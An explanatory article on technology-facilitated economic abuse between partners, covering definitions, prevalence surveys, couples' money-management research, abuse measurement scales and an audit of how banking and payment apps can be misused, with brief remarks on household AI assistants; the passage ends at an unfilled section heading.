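# Technology-facilitated economic abuse between partners and the risks of household AI assistants

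## What economic abuse is and how technology enters it

Economic abuse is the control, exploitation or sabotage of a partner's money, property or ability to earn. Examples include a husband who takes his wife's wages and hands back lunch money, or a woman who runs up debts in her boyfriend's name. Such abuse long predates smartphones, but banking apps, online credit, shared logins and connected homes now let one partner monitor and disrupt the other's economic life from a phone, sometimes long after they have separated. AI assistants that serve a whole household may let an abusive partner see and do more.

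Researchers have not settled on one definition of economic abuse. The United Kingdom's Domestic Abuse Act 2021 covers any behaviour that seriously harms a person's ability to get, use or keep money and other property, or to buy goods and services. *The Development of the Scale of Economic Abuse* (Adams, 2005) similarly describes control over a woman's ability to acquire, use or maintain economic resources. Many people use "financial abuse" to mean the same thing, but *Understanding Economic and Financial Abuse in Intimate Partner Relationships* (Gendered Violence Research Network, 2020), a literature review for an Australian bank, limits that term to money and finances. It uses "economic abuse" for a wider set of behaviours that includes sabotaging a partner's job or studies.

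### Restriction, exploitation and sabotage

*Counting the Cost* (Wilson-Garwood, 2025), a report for the British charity Surviving Economic Abuse, sorts economic abuse into three forms, following the researcher Nicola Sharp-Jeffs.

Restriction means limiting a partner's access to money or belongings. Wilson-Garwood quotes a woman whose partner took her whole salary and, when she asked for lunch money, gave her exactly £3 for a supermarket meal deal. Exploitation means taking or using a partner's resources for one's own benefit, for example by opening a credit card in her name and leaving her to repay the debt. Sabotage means damaging a partner's ability to keep an income or stay solvent, for example by hiding the car keys before a shift. These forms can overlap, since spending on a card in her name is exploitation and also becomes sabotage once the unpaid debt ruins her credit rating.

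Economic abuse often belongs to coercive control, a continuing pattern of behaviour that removes a partner's freedom through fear, dependence and rules. The definition of controlling behaviour used by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) includes exploiting a person's resources and depriving them of the means they need for independence and escape. Adams describes a 1985 study of 312 women in 15 shelters, in which 84% of those whose husband was their only source of income planned to return to him, while 82% of those with some other income planned to separate. The study recorded the women's plans, not what they later did, and it measured dependence regardless of its cause. Still, leaving costs money, so a partner who wants to prevent it has an obvious reason to begin by restricting access to money.

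Luck's *Victim of economic abuse dies every three weeks at hands of ex* reports a charity's analysis of more than 400 official reviews of domestic abuse deaths in England and Wales between 2012 and 2024. The charity found economic abuse by a partner or ex-partner in 231 of the reviews. The review panels had identified it in fewer than half of those, which shows how easily professionals miss it. The reviews cannot show that economic abuse caused the deaths, because they have no comparison group of abused people who survived.

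Economic abuse can occur without violence. In the charity's survey of British women, 44% of those who had experienced economic abuse in the past year reported no other form of domestic abuse.

### Where the technology comes in

Technology-facilitated abuse is abuse committed through digital devices, accounts or services. *What is Financial Abuse?*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), gives several financial examples. An abuser may track a partner's purchases through shared banking access, change a shared password so that she cannot access her welfare benefits, or apply for an online loan using her name, date of birth and social security number. Each is an old tactic carried out by new means, and none requires technical skill.

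Some tactics hardly existed before the technology did. Among the women in the British survey who had experienced economic abuse, 21% had received threatening, offensive or unwanted messages through money transfers. Blocking the sender's phone number doesn't stop these messages, and a woman who receives child support by transfer can hardly block the payments.

A household AI assistant is an AI system that answers or acts for more than one person in a home, or holds data about them. Examples include a voice assistant on the kitchen counter and a chatbot that one partner has connected to the joint bank account and the family calendar. Claims about such systems may concern documented abuse, tested AI behaviour, or risks inferred from how a product works, and these are easily confused. The statistics on economic abuse all concern documented abuse, but they cover money, property and work in general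 and do not measure how often anyone has used an AI assistant this way.

### A partner as the attacker

An abusive partner usually has access already, whereas security engineers tend to picture an attacker as a stranger who wants money and has to break in. In *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Bellini, Lee and colleagues (2023) assume that the abuser knows much of the target's confidential information, including daily routines and login details, and either has the target's devices or can get them through coercion or surveillance.

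A partner has usually seen the other person type their passcode many times and knows the answers to common security questions, such as their mother's maiden name or the name of their first pet. The partner can also often reach the phone that receives the bank's one-time codes. The account may even belong to both of them, in which case the partner is entitled to access it. NNEDV points out that a customer may be able to remove a former partner who was only an authorised user, but may have to close a joint account.

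A partner can also punish refusal, which is the advantage software handles worst. In the British survey, 4% of women said that a partner or ex-partner had taken out credit in their name in the past year, either without their consent or because they were scared to say no. If the lender had phoned to check that the application was genuine, a frightened woman with her partner standing next to her would have said yes.

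Bellini and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Freed and colleagues, use the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) for someone who abuses a product through its normal screens and settings, without technical skill. A plainer name is "ordinary-interface attacker". Some abusers go further, and researchers have recorded cases of tampering with home Wi-Fi routers. But Bellini and colleagues argue that people overrate abusers' technical ability, because simpler methods usually get abusers what they want.

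Defences designed to stop strangers fail against a partner. A password checks that someone knows a secret and a one-time code checks that they have a device, but the partner has both. Fraud detection looks for unusual activity, such as a new phone or a login from another country, but the partner uses the familiar phone on the home network. Bellini and colleagues note that abusive and legitimate use of a financial service often look the same. Alerts help only if the right person reads them, and NNEDV warns that sending them to a phone or mailbox the abuser monitors can put the victim in more danger.

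Companies' security testing also misses ordinary-interface attacks. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws in the code, but these attacks need no flaw because the app works as designed for whoever is holding it. Bellini and colleagues acted out such attacks by hand on 13 mobile banking apps and 17 payment apps. Several apps did not tell the user when the biometric login had changed, for example when somebody added a second fingerprint. Several let a person return to the app without logging in again, or did nothing to stop abuse in the message field of a payment. The audit did not measure how often people exploit these openings. When the researchers reported their findings to the companies, they noticed that none had a channel for safety concerns separate from the one for software bugs.

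An abusive partner's motive also differs from a thief's. A thief moves on when the account is empty or the theft is no longer profitable. An abusive partner may want only to know where the victim bought petrol, or to make her spend another afternoon on the phone to the bank, and may continue for years, even at a loss. Bellini and colleagues expect much of their model to apply to housemates, paid carers and the adult children of elderly parents, who are as close to their targets.

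### How common economic abuse is

The best-known recent British figure comes from a survey that Surviving Economic Abuse commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos surveyed 2,849 women aged 18 and over across the UK online between 25 October and 1 November 2024. The questions covered about thirty behaviours by a partner or ex-partner in the previous twelve months, including withholding login details, stealing money, refusing to pay an agreed share of the bills, and obstructing work or study. Women who reported at least one were counted as having experienced economic abuse.

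On that measure, 15% had experienced economic abuse within the year, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. Restriction affected 9% of all the women, exploitation 11% and sabotage 10%. Nearly as many women reported abuse by an ex-partner (8%) as by a current one (9%). Wilson-Garwood converts the 15% into 4.1 million women and gives a range of 4.07 to 4.18 million. That range is much too narrow, because a margin of 1.3 points on some 27 million women is about 350,000 in each direction.

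Official figures are far lower. ONS (2025) found that 2.7% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced economic abuse by a partner or relative in the year to March 2025. The rate was significantly higher among women than among men, but still far below the charity's figure. The latest release, ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), puts domestic abuse of every kind, by partners and relatives together, at 11.5% of women and 7.6% of men in the year to March 2026. The charity's figure for economic abuse alone is therefore higher than the official one for all domestic abuse. The regional patterns also differ. London had the highest rate of economic abuse in the charity's survey, at 25% of women, while ONS found less domestic abuse in London than in several other regions.

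The questions must explain part of this, since a list of thirty behaviours will prompt more recollections than a short one. Recruitment may also matter, because Ipsos drew its sample from people who had signed up to take surveys, and they knew from the invitation that this one was about abusive behaviour. The 15% is best read as the share of women who recall at least one such act in a year. It is probably too high as an estimate of how many live under sustained economic control, because 59% of the women affected reported one to five behaviours, although one in ten reported more than twenty.

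According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Partner violence* (2023), 16% of Australian women and 7.8% of Australian men have experienced economic abuse by a partner since the age of 15. In the twelve months before the 2021–22 survey, 2.3% of women and 0.9% of men experienced it, though the bureau advises caution with the men's 12-month figure because its sampling error is large. The rate for Australian women since age 15 is about the same as the British charity's rate for a single year.

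*Partner economic abuse*, a survey guide from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lists 14 behaviours and counts an act only if it caused emotional harm or fear. The person must also have lived with the partner, which leaves out many younger couples. Restricting a spouse's access to money because of the spouse's gambling or drug use does not count unless the spouse found the restriction harmful or frightening.

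The two countries' official survey figures are somewhat closer over the longer term. Wilson-Garwood cites Crime Survey figures showing that one in eight women and one in 13 men in England and Wales have experienced economic abuse by a partner since the age of 16. In both countries, men report it at between half and two thirds of the rate for women, so statistics that cover only women leave out a sizeable group of victims.

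### Where the 99% figure comes from

Campaigners often repeat that financial abuse occurs in 99% of domestic violence cases. NNEDV says that 99% of all survivors report some form of it, citing a 2011 briefing by Adrienne Adams. The briefing's figure almost certainly comes from an earlier study, *Development of the Scale of Economic Abuse* (Adams, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008). In that study, 102 of the 103 women interviewed (99%) had experienced economic abuse since their relationship began.

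According to Adams's 2005 thesis, which evidently rests on the same interviews, the women were all clients of five domestic violence shelter programmes in one Midwestern US state. Some lived in the shelters and others used other services. They heard about the study from staff, flyers on the premises, or the interviewers. Adams was building a questionnaire, and began with 120 possible questions gathered from earlier research, advocates and survivors. Shelters were a sensible place to recruit because she needed answers from people who had experienced economic abuse to work out which questions about it belonged together.

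The result supports the conclusion that nearly all women who reach a shelter programme have experienced economic abuse, and anyone who helps them should ask about it. It cannot be used to estimate the share among all victims. Women who seek out a shelter are likely to have suffered worse abuse, or to have less money of their own, than those who never do, and in the British survey 42% of the women who had experienced economic abuse had told nobody. The study included no men. Its interviews also predate smartphone banking apps, so the 99% figure cannot be used to estimate technology's role.

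Samples from the general population give lower figures. In the British survey, 71% of the women who reported another form of domestic abuse in the past year had also experienced economic abuse. The Gendered Violence Research Network cites an analysis of Australia's 2016 national survey in which 48% of women and 35% of men whose most recent abusive partner had abused them emotionally also reported financial abuse.

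## Telling shared money management from financial control

Many acts that those surveys count as economic abuse also happen in happy households. A wife may hold all the couple's savings because her husband hates paperwork, and a husband may see every purchase his wife makes because they share an account. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how couples handle money, and their work helps show what makes an arrangement controlling.

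### How couples organise their money

The British sociologist Jan Pahl sorted couples' arrangements into three kinds in *Patterns of Money Management within Marriage* (1980): one partner manages the whole wage, one pays the other an allowance, or they pool their money. She drew partly on a study of women whose marriages had broken down because of violence, so this research has dealt with control from the start. *My Money, Your Money, Our Money* (Coelho, 2013) sets out the longer list that Pahl later developed with Carolyn Vogler and notes who tends to make the decisions under each arrangement.

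| Arrangement | How it works | Who tends to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One manager ("whole wage") | One partner runs the household budget and the other keeps only some spending money | Usually the man, even where the woman does the budgeting |
| Allowance | The main earner pays the other a fixed sum for housekeeping and keeps the rest | The earner, who also sets the sum |
| Pooling | All income goes into a common pot, usually a joint account | Both, though the higher earner has more say |
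| Partial pooling | Each pays part of their income into a common pot and keeps the rest | More often the higher earner |
| Separate accounts | Each keeps their own income and pays for certain bills | Each decides about their own money |

The usual ways couples manage money have changed over the generations. Pahl (2005), in *Individualisation et modèles de gestion des finances au sein des familles*, cites a 1950s study of 337 men in England, 70% of whom gave their wives a housekeeping allowance. Among the 102 couples she studied between 1982 and 1984, only 22% used an allowance and 56% pooled their money. Another 14% left everything to one manager, usually the wife, and 9% kept their money separate. High earners have since moved further towards separate money. According to Lancaster University's *Gender revolutions in who holds the purse strings*, joint management among couples in the top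 5% of earnings fell from 54% of those born before 1950 to 37% of those born after 1980. The type of arrangement is therefore weak evidence of abuse, since treating an allowance as a sign of abuse would implicate most of the men in the 1950s study.

Pahl's research also relies on a distinction between managing money and controlling it, which Coelho traces to a 1982 work by Edwards. Controlling money means deciding what it is for. Managing it means carrying out those decisions, for example by paying the gas bill or making the food budget last until Friday. Different people often do the two jobs. Hu's *Divergent Gender Revolutions*, an analysis of 11,730 British couples, describes "back-seat" management, in which the man keeps most of the money and leaves his partner the chore of daily expenses, so she may do all the shopping and still have little say. Pooling doesn't guarantee an equal say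 either. Coelho cites Vogler and Pahl's finding that only 39% of couples who pooled their earnings said both partners were equally responsible for financial decisions.

*Pooling Finances and Relationship Satisfaction* (Gladstone, Garbinsky and Mogilner, 2018) notes that some feminists have argued for separate accounts because a woman with her own money depends less on her partner. Separate accounts work best when both partners earn about the same. Pahl interviewed Charles and Jane, two accountants who each paid about 45% of their salary into a joint account. Charles earned more, so he always had more left to spend. The gap can widen once a couple has children. Pahl cites a study of two-earner households where the mother had returned to full-time work. Childcare was paid for from the mother's income in 49% of cases and from the father's in 17%. Such a household is unequal, but that does not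 necessarily mean one partner is controlling the other.

### An experiment with joint accounts

A joint account lets an abusive partner see and take a great deal, but that does not make joint accounts bad for couples in general. In *Common Cents*, Olson, Rick and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of joint accounts on 230 engaged or newly married couples who had entirely separate accounts and had not decided what to do next. They randomly assigned each couple to merge their money in a joint account and stop using their separate ones, to keep separate accounts, or to do as they liked. Most couples in the third group kept their money separate.

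The couples answered repeated surveys over two years. Relationship quality declined steadily among those with separate accounts and those left to choose, as it usually does early in a marriage, but stayed about the same among those with a joint account. Scott Rick, one of the researchers, suggests in *How much do you need to know about how your spouse spends*, an article for The Conversation, that a joint account reduces scorekeeping. Couples with one were more likely to agree that a partner who does a favour is owed nothing in return.

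This study is valuable because it used random assignment. Reynolds (2023) describes earlier research that linked joint accounts to better relationships and found that couples who pooled all their money were more likely to be together 12 to 14 years later. But happy couples may be more willing to pool their money in the first place. Staying together is also a doubtful measure of success, since some partners stay because they cannot afford to leave.

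The experiment is weak evidence about abusive relationships. A controlling partner seems unlikely to let researchers decide where the money goes, and an average can hide a few couples for whom merging went badly. Rick recommends putting all income into a joint account, with a separate account for each partner attached to it, so that each knows roughly how much the other spends without seeing every purchase. He adds that a relationship "on thin ice" may need complete transparency, but that would be bad advice for a couple in trouble because one partner already watches everything the other buys.

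### What the abuse scales count

Researchers who measure economic abuse by questionnaire distinguish it from ordinary money management mostly through wording. EMERGE's *Scale of Economic Abuse (SEA)* reproduces all 28 items of the scale that Adams and her colleagues published in 2008. The interviewer introduces them as "things some men do to hurt their partner or ex-partner financially", and the woman says how often each has happened. Seventeen items concern economic control and eleven concern exploitation. *The Revised Scale of Economic Abuse (SEA2)* (Adams, Greeson and colleagues, 2020) updates the scale to address limitations in existing measures and has 14 items.

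Many of the items in EMERGE's *Revised Scale of Economic Abuse (SEA2)* specify that the woman did not agree. They describe a partner who decided how she could spend money "rather than letting you spend it how you saw fit", took out a loan in her name "without your permission", or made her borrow "when you didn't want to". The answers run from "never" to "very often", so a single bad week scores lower than an ongoing pattern. The revision also dropped two items that would describe many ordinary marriages: "Demand to know how money was spent" and "Make important financial decisions without talking with you about it first".

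Other items have no such qualification. "Hide money so that you could not find it" would also fit a woman who had asked her husband to hide the holiday savings from her. Respondents have to rely on the scale's introduction to exclude such cases. In *Exploring factors associated with pregnant women's experiences of material hardship during COVID-19*, an American survey that used the revised scale, participants read that the list contained behaviours people sometimes use to control their partners financially, so each woman could judge whether the hiding was a form of control. If a program compared bank records with the same list, nobody would make that judgement.

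The scales have other limits as a way to tell shared money management from control. EMERGE explains how to average the answers to the original scale but gives no cutoff score for abuse. According to *The association between intimate partner violence type and mental health*, a study of migrant women in Spain, the revised scale's designers validated it with women using domestic violence services, few of whom would have been describing a cooperative arrangement. Researchers also change the items to suit the community. *Associations Among Beliefs Supporting Patriarchal Principles, Conflict Avoidance, and Economic Violence*, a study of ultra-Orthodox Jewish couples, added "Your partner made you go to work", whereas the American scales cover being kept from a job but not being made to work.

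### What the public counts as abuse

Most people recognise the plainest forms of economic abuse. In October 2025 Ipsos asked 5,094 UK adults to imagine a friend describing one of six behaviours by a partner or ex-partner, and to say whether they would consider it economic abuse. The Home Office and the charity Surviving Economic Abuse published the results in 2026, in the charity's *Shocking new study finds one in five young men don't consider controlling*. It reports that 65% of adults recognised all six behaviours as abuse. Among men aged 18 to 24, 19% said that controlling how the friend spent their own money was probably or definitely not abuse, compared with 6% of men aged 45 to 54. For taking out credit in the friend's name without consent, or when the friend was scared to refuse, the figures were 16% and 4%. The age differences are statistically significant, though most young men did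 not say that either behaviour wasn't abuse.

Ipsos used the word "controlled" in its question about spending, so the people who disagreed were disputing the label for conduct already described to them as control. People agree less about conduct that resembles everyday sharing. Bankwest's *Almost half of West Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse* (2026) reports that 72% of those surveyed called it abusive to use banking information, shared accounts or alerts to monitor, question or control a partner's spending. Only 60% said the same of opening a partner's banking app without permission, and 39% of reading a partner's texts or emails without permission. People seem to object more to what someone does with the information than to how they got it. But the spending question combined monitoring, questioning and control, so some of the 28% who did not call this abusive may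 have been thinking of a husband who asks about a charge he doesn't recognise.

Abusers may not recognise the behaviour as abuse either. In the same survey, 30% of respondents admitted to at least one of the listed acts, and only a third of those had seen it as technology-facilitated abuse at the time. Asking people whether they control their partner is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

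### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Research on household money and on abuse suggests five more useful questions. Nobody has validated them as a set, and they are meant to guide a conversation rather than produce a score.

1. Can each partner refuse the arrangement, and withdraw their consent later?
2. Does visibility run both ways?
3. Can each partner get money for essentials without asking?
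4. What happens when one of them says no?
5. Can either of them leave the arrangement?

Consent matters because many items on the scales depend on it. A joint loan, for example, is exploitation rather than ordinary borrowing if a man made his partner sign for it. But couples seldom agree explicitly on how to manage money, and most drift into their arrangements. Coelho, following the economist Amartya Sen, adds that in some societies women identify their own wellbeing so closely with the family's that they hardly perceive interests of their own. Such a woman could truthfully say that she had consented. Whether she can withdraw her consent is a better guide than whether she originally gave it. A wife who was happy at 25 for her husband to manage all the money should be able to get her own bank card at 40 if she asks for one.

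One-way visibility is a familiar part of financial control, and the revised scale includes both demanding receipts and keeping financial information from a partner. It was also once common. *Patterns of Money Management within Marriage* cites an earlier study in which 27 of 45 wives did not know how much their husbands earned. Equal visibility does not guarantee equality, because both partners may see the bank statement while only one has to explain the spending. Privacy also has innocent uses. The reason Pahl's interviewees gave most often for keeping some money separate was that they could not buy their partner a present from a joint account. A woman secretly saving to leave a violent man would also fail a test based on visibility, but she is right to hide the money.

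Access to essentials matters, as the case of the woman who had to ask for money to buy a sandwich shows. In a poor household, though, a partner may go without because there is no money. Coelho notes that wives who run the budget on a low income tend to cut their own spending to a minimum, even though they hold the money. A wealthy abuser might pay generously for food and clothes while forbidding his wife to work. Lack of access to essentials is therefore a serious sign when the household has money to spare, but having access is only weak evidence that a partner is not being controlled.

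What happens after a refusal is probably the most revealing of the five. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Young adults are twice as likely to miss economic abuse red flags* quotes Lara, a survivor whose husband took her bank card while she slept, forced her to buy him clothes they couldn't afford, and started a fight if she objected. Her friends dismissed it as "just arguments", and the difference can be hard to see because ordinary couples argue about money too. Even the newlyweds in the joint-account experiment were asked whether they had recently shouted at each other. A single argument shows little, so it matters more whether saying no brings threats or lost money often enough that the person stops saying it. Someone who stopped years ago has no recent refusal to describe, so it helps to ask what she thinks would happen if she refused.

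Whether a partner can leave matters because control often works by making them dependent. But many people find it hard to leave for reasons their partner did not create, such as a mortgage or a part-time wage. The law can also make leaving harder. Hu explains that British spouses divide the assets they built up during a marriage equally, while the split between unmarried partners depends on what each contributed. An unmarried partner who stayed at home with the children could therefore receive much less. It is fairer to consider only whether a spouse could change the arrangement, for example by having their wages paid into their own account next month, and stay married.

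If one partner can't safely refuse the other, that should outweigh good answers about consent, access and openness. These are of little use to someone whose partner punishes her for using them.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a man who has lost several months' pay on betting sites asks his wife to hold his bank card and check his receipts. He could truthfully report that she decides how he spends money, makes him ask for it and demands receipts, which are all items on the revised scale. She may also have a grievance, because the original scale lists gambling with shared money as exploitation. Since he asked for the limits, the main test is whether he can end them. They would not protect him if he could end them the moment he wanted to gamble, but a delay that both agreed beforehand, say a week, leaves the decision with him. After the delay, she can move her own savings out of his reach, but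 she cannot keep holding his wages. It also matters who first raised the problem, since a controlling partner can call any spending an addiction.

An allowance from a single earner is harder to judge, because Adams lists allowances among the tactics that abused women report, yet they were once the usual arrangement in English marriages. Some dependence comes with having one income. *Examining the Psychometric Properties of the Revised Scale of Economic Abuse* tested the scale on 371 married housewives in Iran, most of whom would have been dependent in this way. The terms of the allowance are more informative than the dependence itself. A wife who is paid into her account on the first of every month does not have to ask for money, while one who gets cash on request has to account for each need. Hu points out that a housekeeping allowance gives its recipient little power because it is meant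 for housekeeping, so a fair arrangement would include some money for no stated purpose. The wife should also know what her husband earns. The hardest test may come if she looks for a job, because a husband who values the arrangement only as a division of labour has no reason to stop her.

In an extended family, the person who manages the money may be neither partner. A couple might live with his parents and hand their wages to his mother. If husband and wife both have to ask her for money, she may be controlling both of them, but he isn't controlling his wife's money. If his mother gives him cash freely but questions his wife about every bus fare, he benefits from a restriction he did not impose, and what he does when his wife objects matters. The American scales cover only what a partner did, so they could miss this or blame the wrong person. Researchers do adapt their measures to other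 settings. *Development and validation of the Economic Coercion Scale-20 (ECS-20)* (Miedema, Cheong and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses survey data from 930 married women in Matlab, Bangladesh. Leaving the pool is also harder in such a family, because anyone who keeps their own wages may lose their home.

The test's question about consent may not work for a woman with advanced dementia, because she may be unable to agree to her husband's management of her money. Letting her cancel it whenever she is upset could also leave her open to fraud. Her wishes from when she was well must then stand in for her present consent, ideally through a power of attorney she granted at the time. Somebody else, such as a daughter, must be able to read the statements in her place and challenge the husband. The other questions still apply. She may be unable to follow an investment but still able to buy her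 own lunch, and a husband who takes her purse away to save time restricts her more than her illness requires. Others should also check that she has dementia, because an abusive husband could claim she is confused in order to take over her accounts.

### One alert in two households

All five questions depend on facts a bank does not have. Suppose a woman spends £38 at a chemist's, and the bank sends an alert to her husband's phone because the card belongs to their joint account.

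In one household, the couple turned on purchase alerts for both phones after somebody cloned their card. When an alert arrives, the man glances at it, recognises the shop and goes back to work. In another household, the man turned on the alerts himself, for his phone only. When his partner buys something, he rings her within a minute and wants a photograph of the receipt. She takes half the items back and leaves the card at home the next time she goes shopping.

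The bank's record of the purchase is identical in both cases. The bank's settings would show that only one phone receives alerts in the second household, but that is also true of many couples in which one partner deals with the bank. The refund also appears on the statement, but people often return things to chemists. An AI assistant connected to the account would have only this information unless somebody told it about the phone call.

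Months of data would help somewhat. Frequent refunds or a sudden end to her card payments could justify a closer look, though software that searched for them would also flag innocent couples. The worst cases may be the hardest to spot. Once the woman in the second household has stopped buying anything he might question, her account shows no refunds or odd purchases and looks like that of someone careful with money.

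## Watching, rationing and blocking a partner's money through apps

An app that alerts a man whenever his partner buys something may also let him freeze her card, change her password or move money out of the account.

The most detailed evidence of how abusers control a partner's money through apps comes from the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York, where volunteers help people secure their phones and accounts against a partner or ex-partner. For *Paying the Price*, Bellini (2023) searched the clinic's records for words such as "bank" and "stole money" and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 158 clients helped between 2018 and 2022. Bellini, who also led the audit of banking and payment apps, then interviewed 16 professionals, including family lawyers, financial planners and insurance agents, about abusers' motives. All 16 had worked with victims, and five had also worked with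 abusers.

She lists 34 kinds of attack in five categories.

| Category | What the abuser relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or authorised use | Owning the account, or having permission to use it | A man kept every account in his own name |
| Account compromise | Getting into an account that belongs to the victim | An abuser closed a victim's oldest credit card |
| Harmful messages or reports | No access at all | A man falsely reported how a woman was spending her benefits, and the payments stopped |
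| Deception and identity theft | Misleading the victim, or misleading others about her | A husband gave his wife's employer new bank details and took two weeks of her pay |
| Bypassing physical defences | Reaching her devices, post or papers | A man took a woman's phone for a day or two at a time |

Bellini also identifies four motives: to restrict, exploit, sabotage and monitor. The first three match the usual forms of economic abuse. The professionals said restriction was the most common motive.

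The study shows what abusers do but not how often, because every client had already gone to a support service with a technology problem. Most were English-speaking women who had left the abuser. The files contain victims' accounts, and in a few cases nobody had seen the abuser act. Many victims had some confirmation, such as a security alert from the bank or a taunt from the abuser afterwards. The evidence on motives is weaker, because Bellini asked professionals about abusers and did not interview abusers.

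### How a partner gets access

Some abusers need no password because they already own or control the accounts and devices. One woman told the clinic that her partner held all the accounts in his own name, which made her "invisible to the banks and utility providers". Other abusers controlled the phone or laptop that their partner used for banking. One man took all the family's devices, including the children's, after showing the police his receipts for them.

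Both partners have a right to a joint account, whoever pays into it. In *Designing Out Economic Abuse in the UK Banking Industry*, Royal, Wiper and Barros Pena (2025) describe abusers who withdrew large sums from a joint account they had never paid into. Some abusers also made their partner rely entirely on the joint account while keeping their own money separate.

Delegated access is permission for a person or program to see or use someone else's account. In Bellini's cases, some victims granted it because the abuser persuaded them to add him as an authorised user of a credit card. An authorised user can spend on the card, but the account owner owes the debt. It is easy to give such permission early in a relationship and later forget about it.

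Other abusers had no permission and used the victim's own login, which they got while she was busy or by threatening violence. Some victims had stored their card numbers and PINs in a password manager, a program that keeps login details in one place. Others had not realised that their browser was saving their passwords. In either case, someone who could unlock the device might reach all the accounts at once.

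In Bankwest's survey of West Australians, 14% said a partner had opened their banking app without permission at least once. The question would miss people who handed over the phone because they were afraid to refuse.

### What an account reveals

A partner's bank balance shows whether she could afford the deposit on a flat. Her transactions show where she shops and when, and often roughly where she was at the time. An abuser who sees a payment to a solicitor could infer that she plans to leave. A Canadian guide for victims, *digital financial abuse happening to you*, lists tracking a person's movements through their transactions as a tactic.

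These records can expose the abuser too. One of the clinic's clients discovered that her partner was using her card when a shop in a part of the city she never visited emailed her a receipt for hundreds of dollars. He had added the card to the digital wallet on his phone, so he didn't need to take it from her purse.

The professionals told Bellini that abusers often watched a partner's spending while the two were fighting a court case. They also said it was hard to prove that monitoring was harmful, because the abuser may take nothing. Some victims responded by paying in cash, which hides the shop and the time of the purchase. But the withdrawal still appears on the statement, and an abuser who finds no card payments may start asking about the cash.

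Savings are also hard to hide. In the interviews that Bellini and colleagues held for their app audit, a manager described victims who kept money from relatives in a payment app as an escape fund, so that it wouldn't show in the main bank account. Another professional described a woman whose partner saw a notification that she had received birthday money through such an app. His fingerprint already unlocked her phone, and she lost her savings.

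Monitoring is probably the most common of these behaviours. In the Bankwest survey, 19% said a partner had used banking information, shared accounts or alerts to monitor, question or control their spending. This had happened once to 8% and three or more times to 7%. The one-off cases may include ordinary arguments about spending. No more than 6% of any generation admitted to doing it themselves, which fits the survey's finding that many people don't see such behaviour as abuse.

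### Rationing, blocking and taking

An abuser can question every purchase just by seeing the account, but rationing also requires control of the money. Some of the clinic's clients had no income except an allowance from the abuser, who might load a fixed sum onto a card each month and refuse to add more. Another woman depended on her ex-husband's credit account when she could not work. He repeatedly threatened to remove her from it if she upset him, which he could do as the account owner. The owner of a card account can often lower another user's limit too. Bellini's examples concern allowances and threats of removal, so abuse through spending limits is better treated as a risk inferred from how these products work.

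An abuser can also ration a partner's access to something they share by using it up. One man used up the household's internet data by gaming online, and the children had to use the school's connection. Another abuser ran up charges on expensive phone numbers until the victim had no credit left to call her family.

Some abusers present their control as help. One professional described a man who offers to take care of every bill, and said outsiders do not notice that his partner has no say in whether the bills get paid. In one case, a man told his partner that he had paid a utility bill online, and she learned from a reminder email that he had not.

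Blocking can do lasting damage even when the abuser takes no money. After the abuser closed one client's oldest credit card, the company refused to reopen it and her credit score fell. Other abusers cancelled grocery orders or changed delivery times. The woman whose partner kept her phone for a day or two at a time ran a business, and her customers called her on that number. Victims without a phone also could not receive emergency money from friends or the codes they needed to log in to their other accounts. Reporting the phone as stolen was difficult because the abuser would give it back.

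When an abuser changes the password to an account, the victim may have to keep trying to get back in because her money is still there. One woman said she was always on the phone to the fraud team or customer service, and that neither would take responsibility.

Some abusers transferred a partner's income to their own accounts, sometimes regularly. One said he did not "feel like spending" his own money. Others sold shares or cryptocurrency, which were difficult or impossible to recover. Companies struggled to help because the transactions appeared genuine. When one woman complained about furniture she had not ordered, the company told her the purchase looked fine because it had come through her own account.

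Opening a new account does not always end the abuse. One client said her abuser and his new partner got around every change she made, and once posted her new account details and password on a classified ads site. She could not easily take the post down because she had not posted it.

Blocking access is less common than these cases might suggest. Royal and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of British women by the charity Surviving Economic Abuse, in which 5% said a partner or ex-partner had controlled their access to their personal bank account in the past year. In answer to another question, 3% said they had lost access to a joint account in this way.

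### What the audit of apps found

The clinic's cases document actual abuse. Bellini and colleagues instead audited apps to test what abusers could do with them. They first searched for earlier studies of technology-facilitated abuse and found 81 papers, ten of which met their criteria. From those ten, they listed 16 harms in five groups: denial of service, harmful content, misrepresentation, surveillance and theft.

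Between February 2022 and January 2023, the researchers tried such attacks on their own phones. They acted as two kinds of abuser, one who could unlock the victim's phone and one who had no access to her phone or accounts. For banking, they used accounts that team members already held, because opening new ones would have appeared on their financial records. The sample therefore isn't representative, though it includes six of the ten largest consumer banks in the United States. Some of the apps may have changed since.

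| What the researchers found | Banking apps (13) | Payment apps (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Logged the user out after someone added a fingerprint or face | 13 | 0 |
| Showed a card's PIN in the app | 4 | 4 |
| Let the user freeze a card instantly, without a further check | 11 | 4 |
| Made some transaction details visible to other people by default | 0 | 5 |
| Stopped abusive words in a payment message | 0 | 0 |
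| Let the user block another person | 2 | 4 |

Only four of the payment apps came with a card, and all four let users view the PIN or freeze the card. The two banking apps in the last row had tools to limit, report or block other users.

The banking apps were much better at handling a new fingerprint, but four of them did not explain why fingerprint login had stopped working, so a customer could easily mistake this for a fault. The payment apps gave no sign that anything had changed.

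Instant card freezing is harder to call a mistake, because people need to stop a card at once if they lose their purse or a partner takes it. But an abuser with a woman's phone can use the same feature to freeze her card while she is at a supermarket till. An extra check would slow down the abuser, but also anyone with an urgent need to freeze their own card.

The researchers also read the terms of 16 payment apps. Eleven made the account owner responsible for anything another person did with their login. If a woman gave up her password under threat, the company could therefore hold her liable for what her partner did with it. Only five of the 16 apps prohibited harassment.

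Some people in the industry took a similar view. The researchers showed 12 professionals from banks, other financial firms and support organisations a fictional case in which a man takes money from his partner's business account. The account holder does not stop him because he fears his partner will carry out a threat to report him for misusing funds. One bank security contractor compared sharing a login to handing someone the keys to a Ferrari. The account holder had authorised his partner's phone when he trusted him and is now too frightened to object, so advice that might be fair about strangers does not fit his case.

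### Abuse in the payment reference

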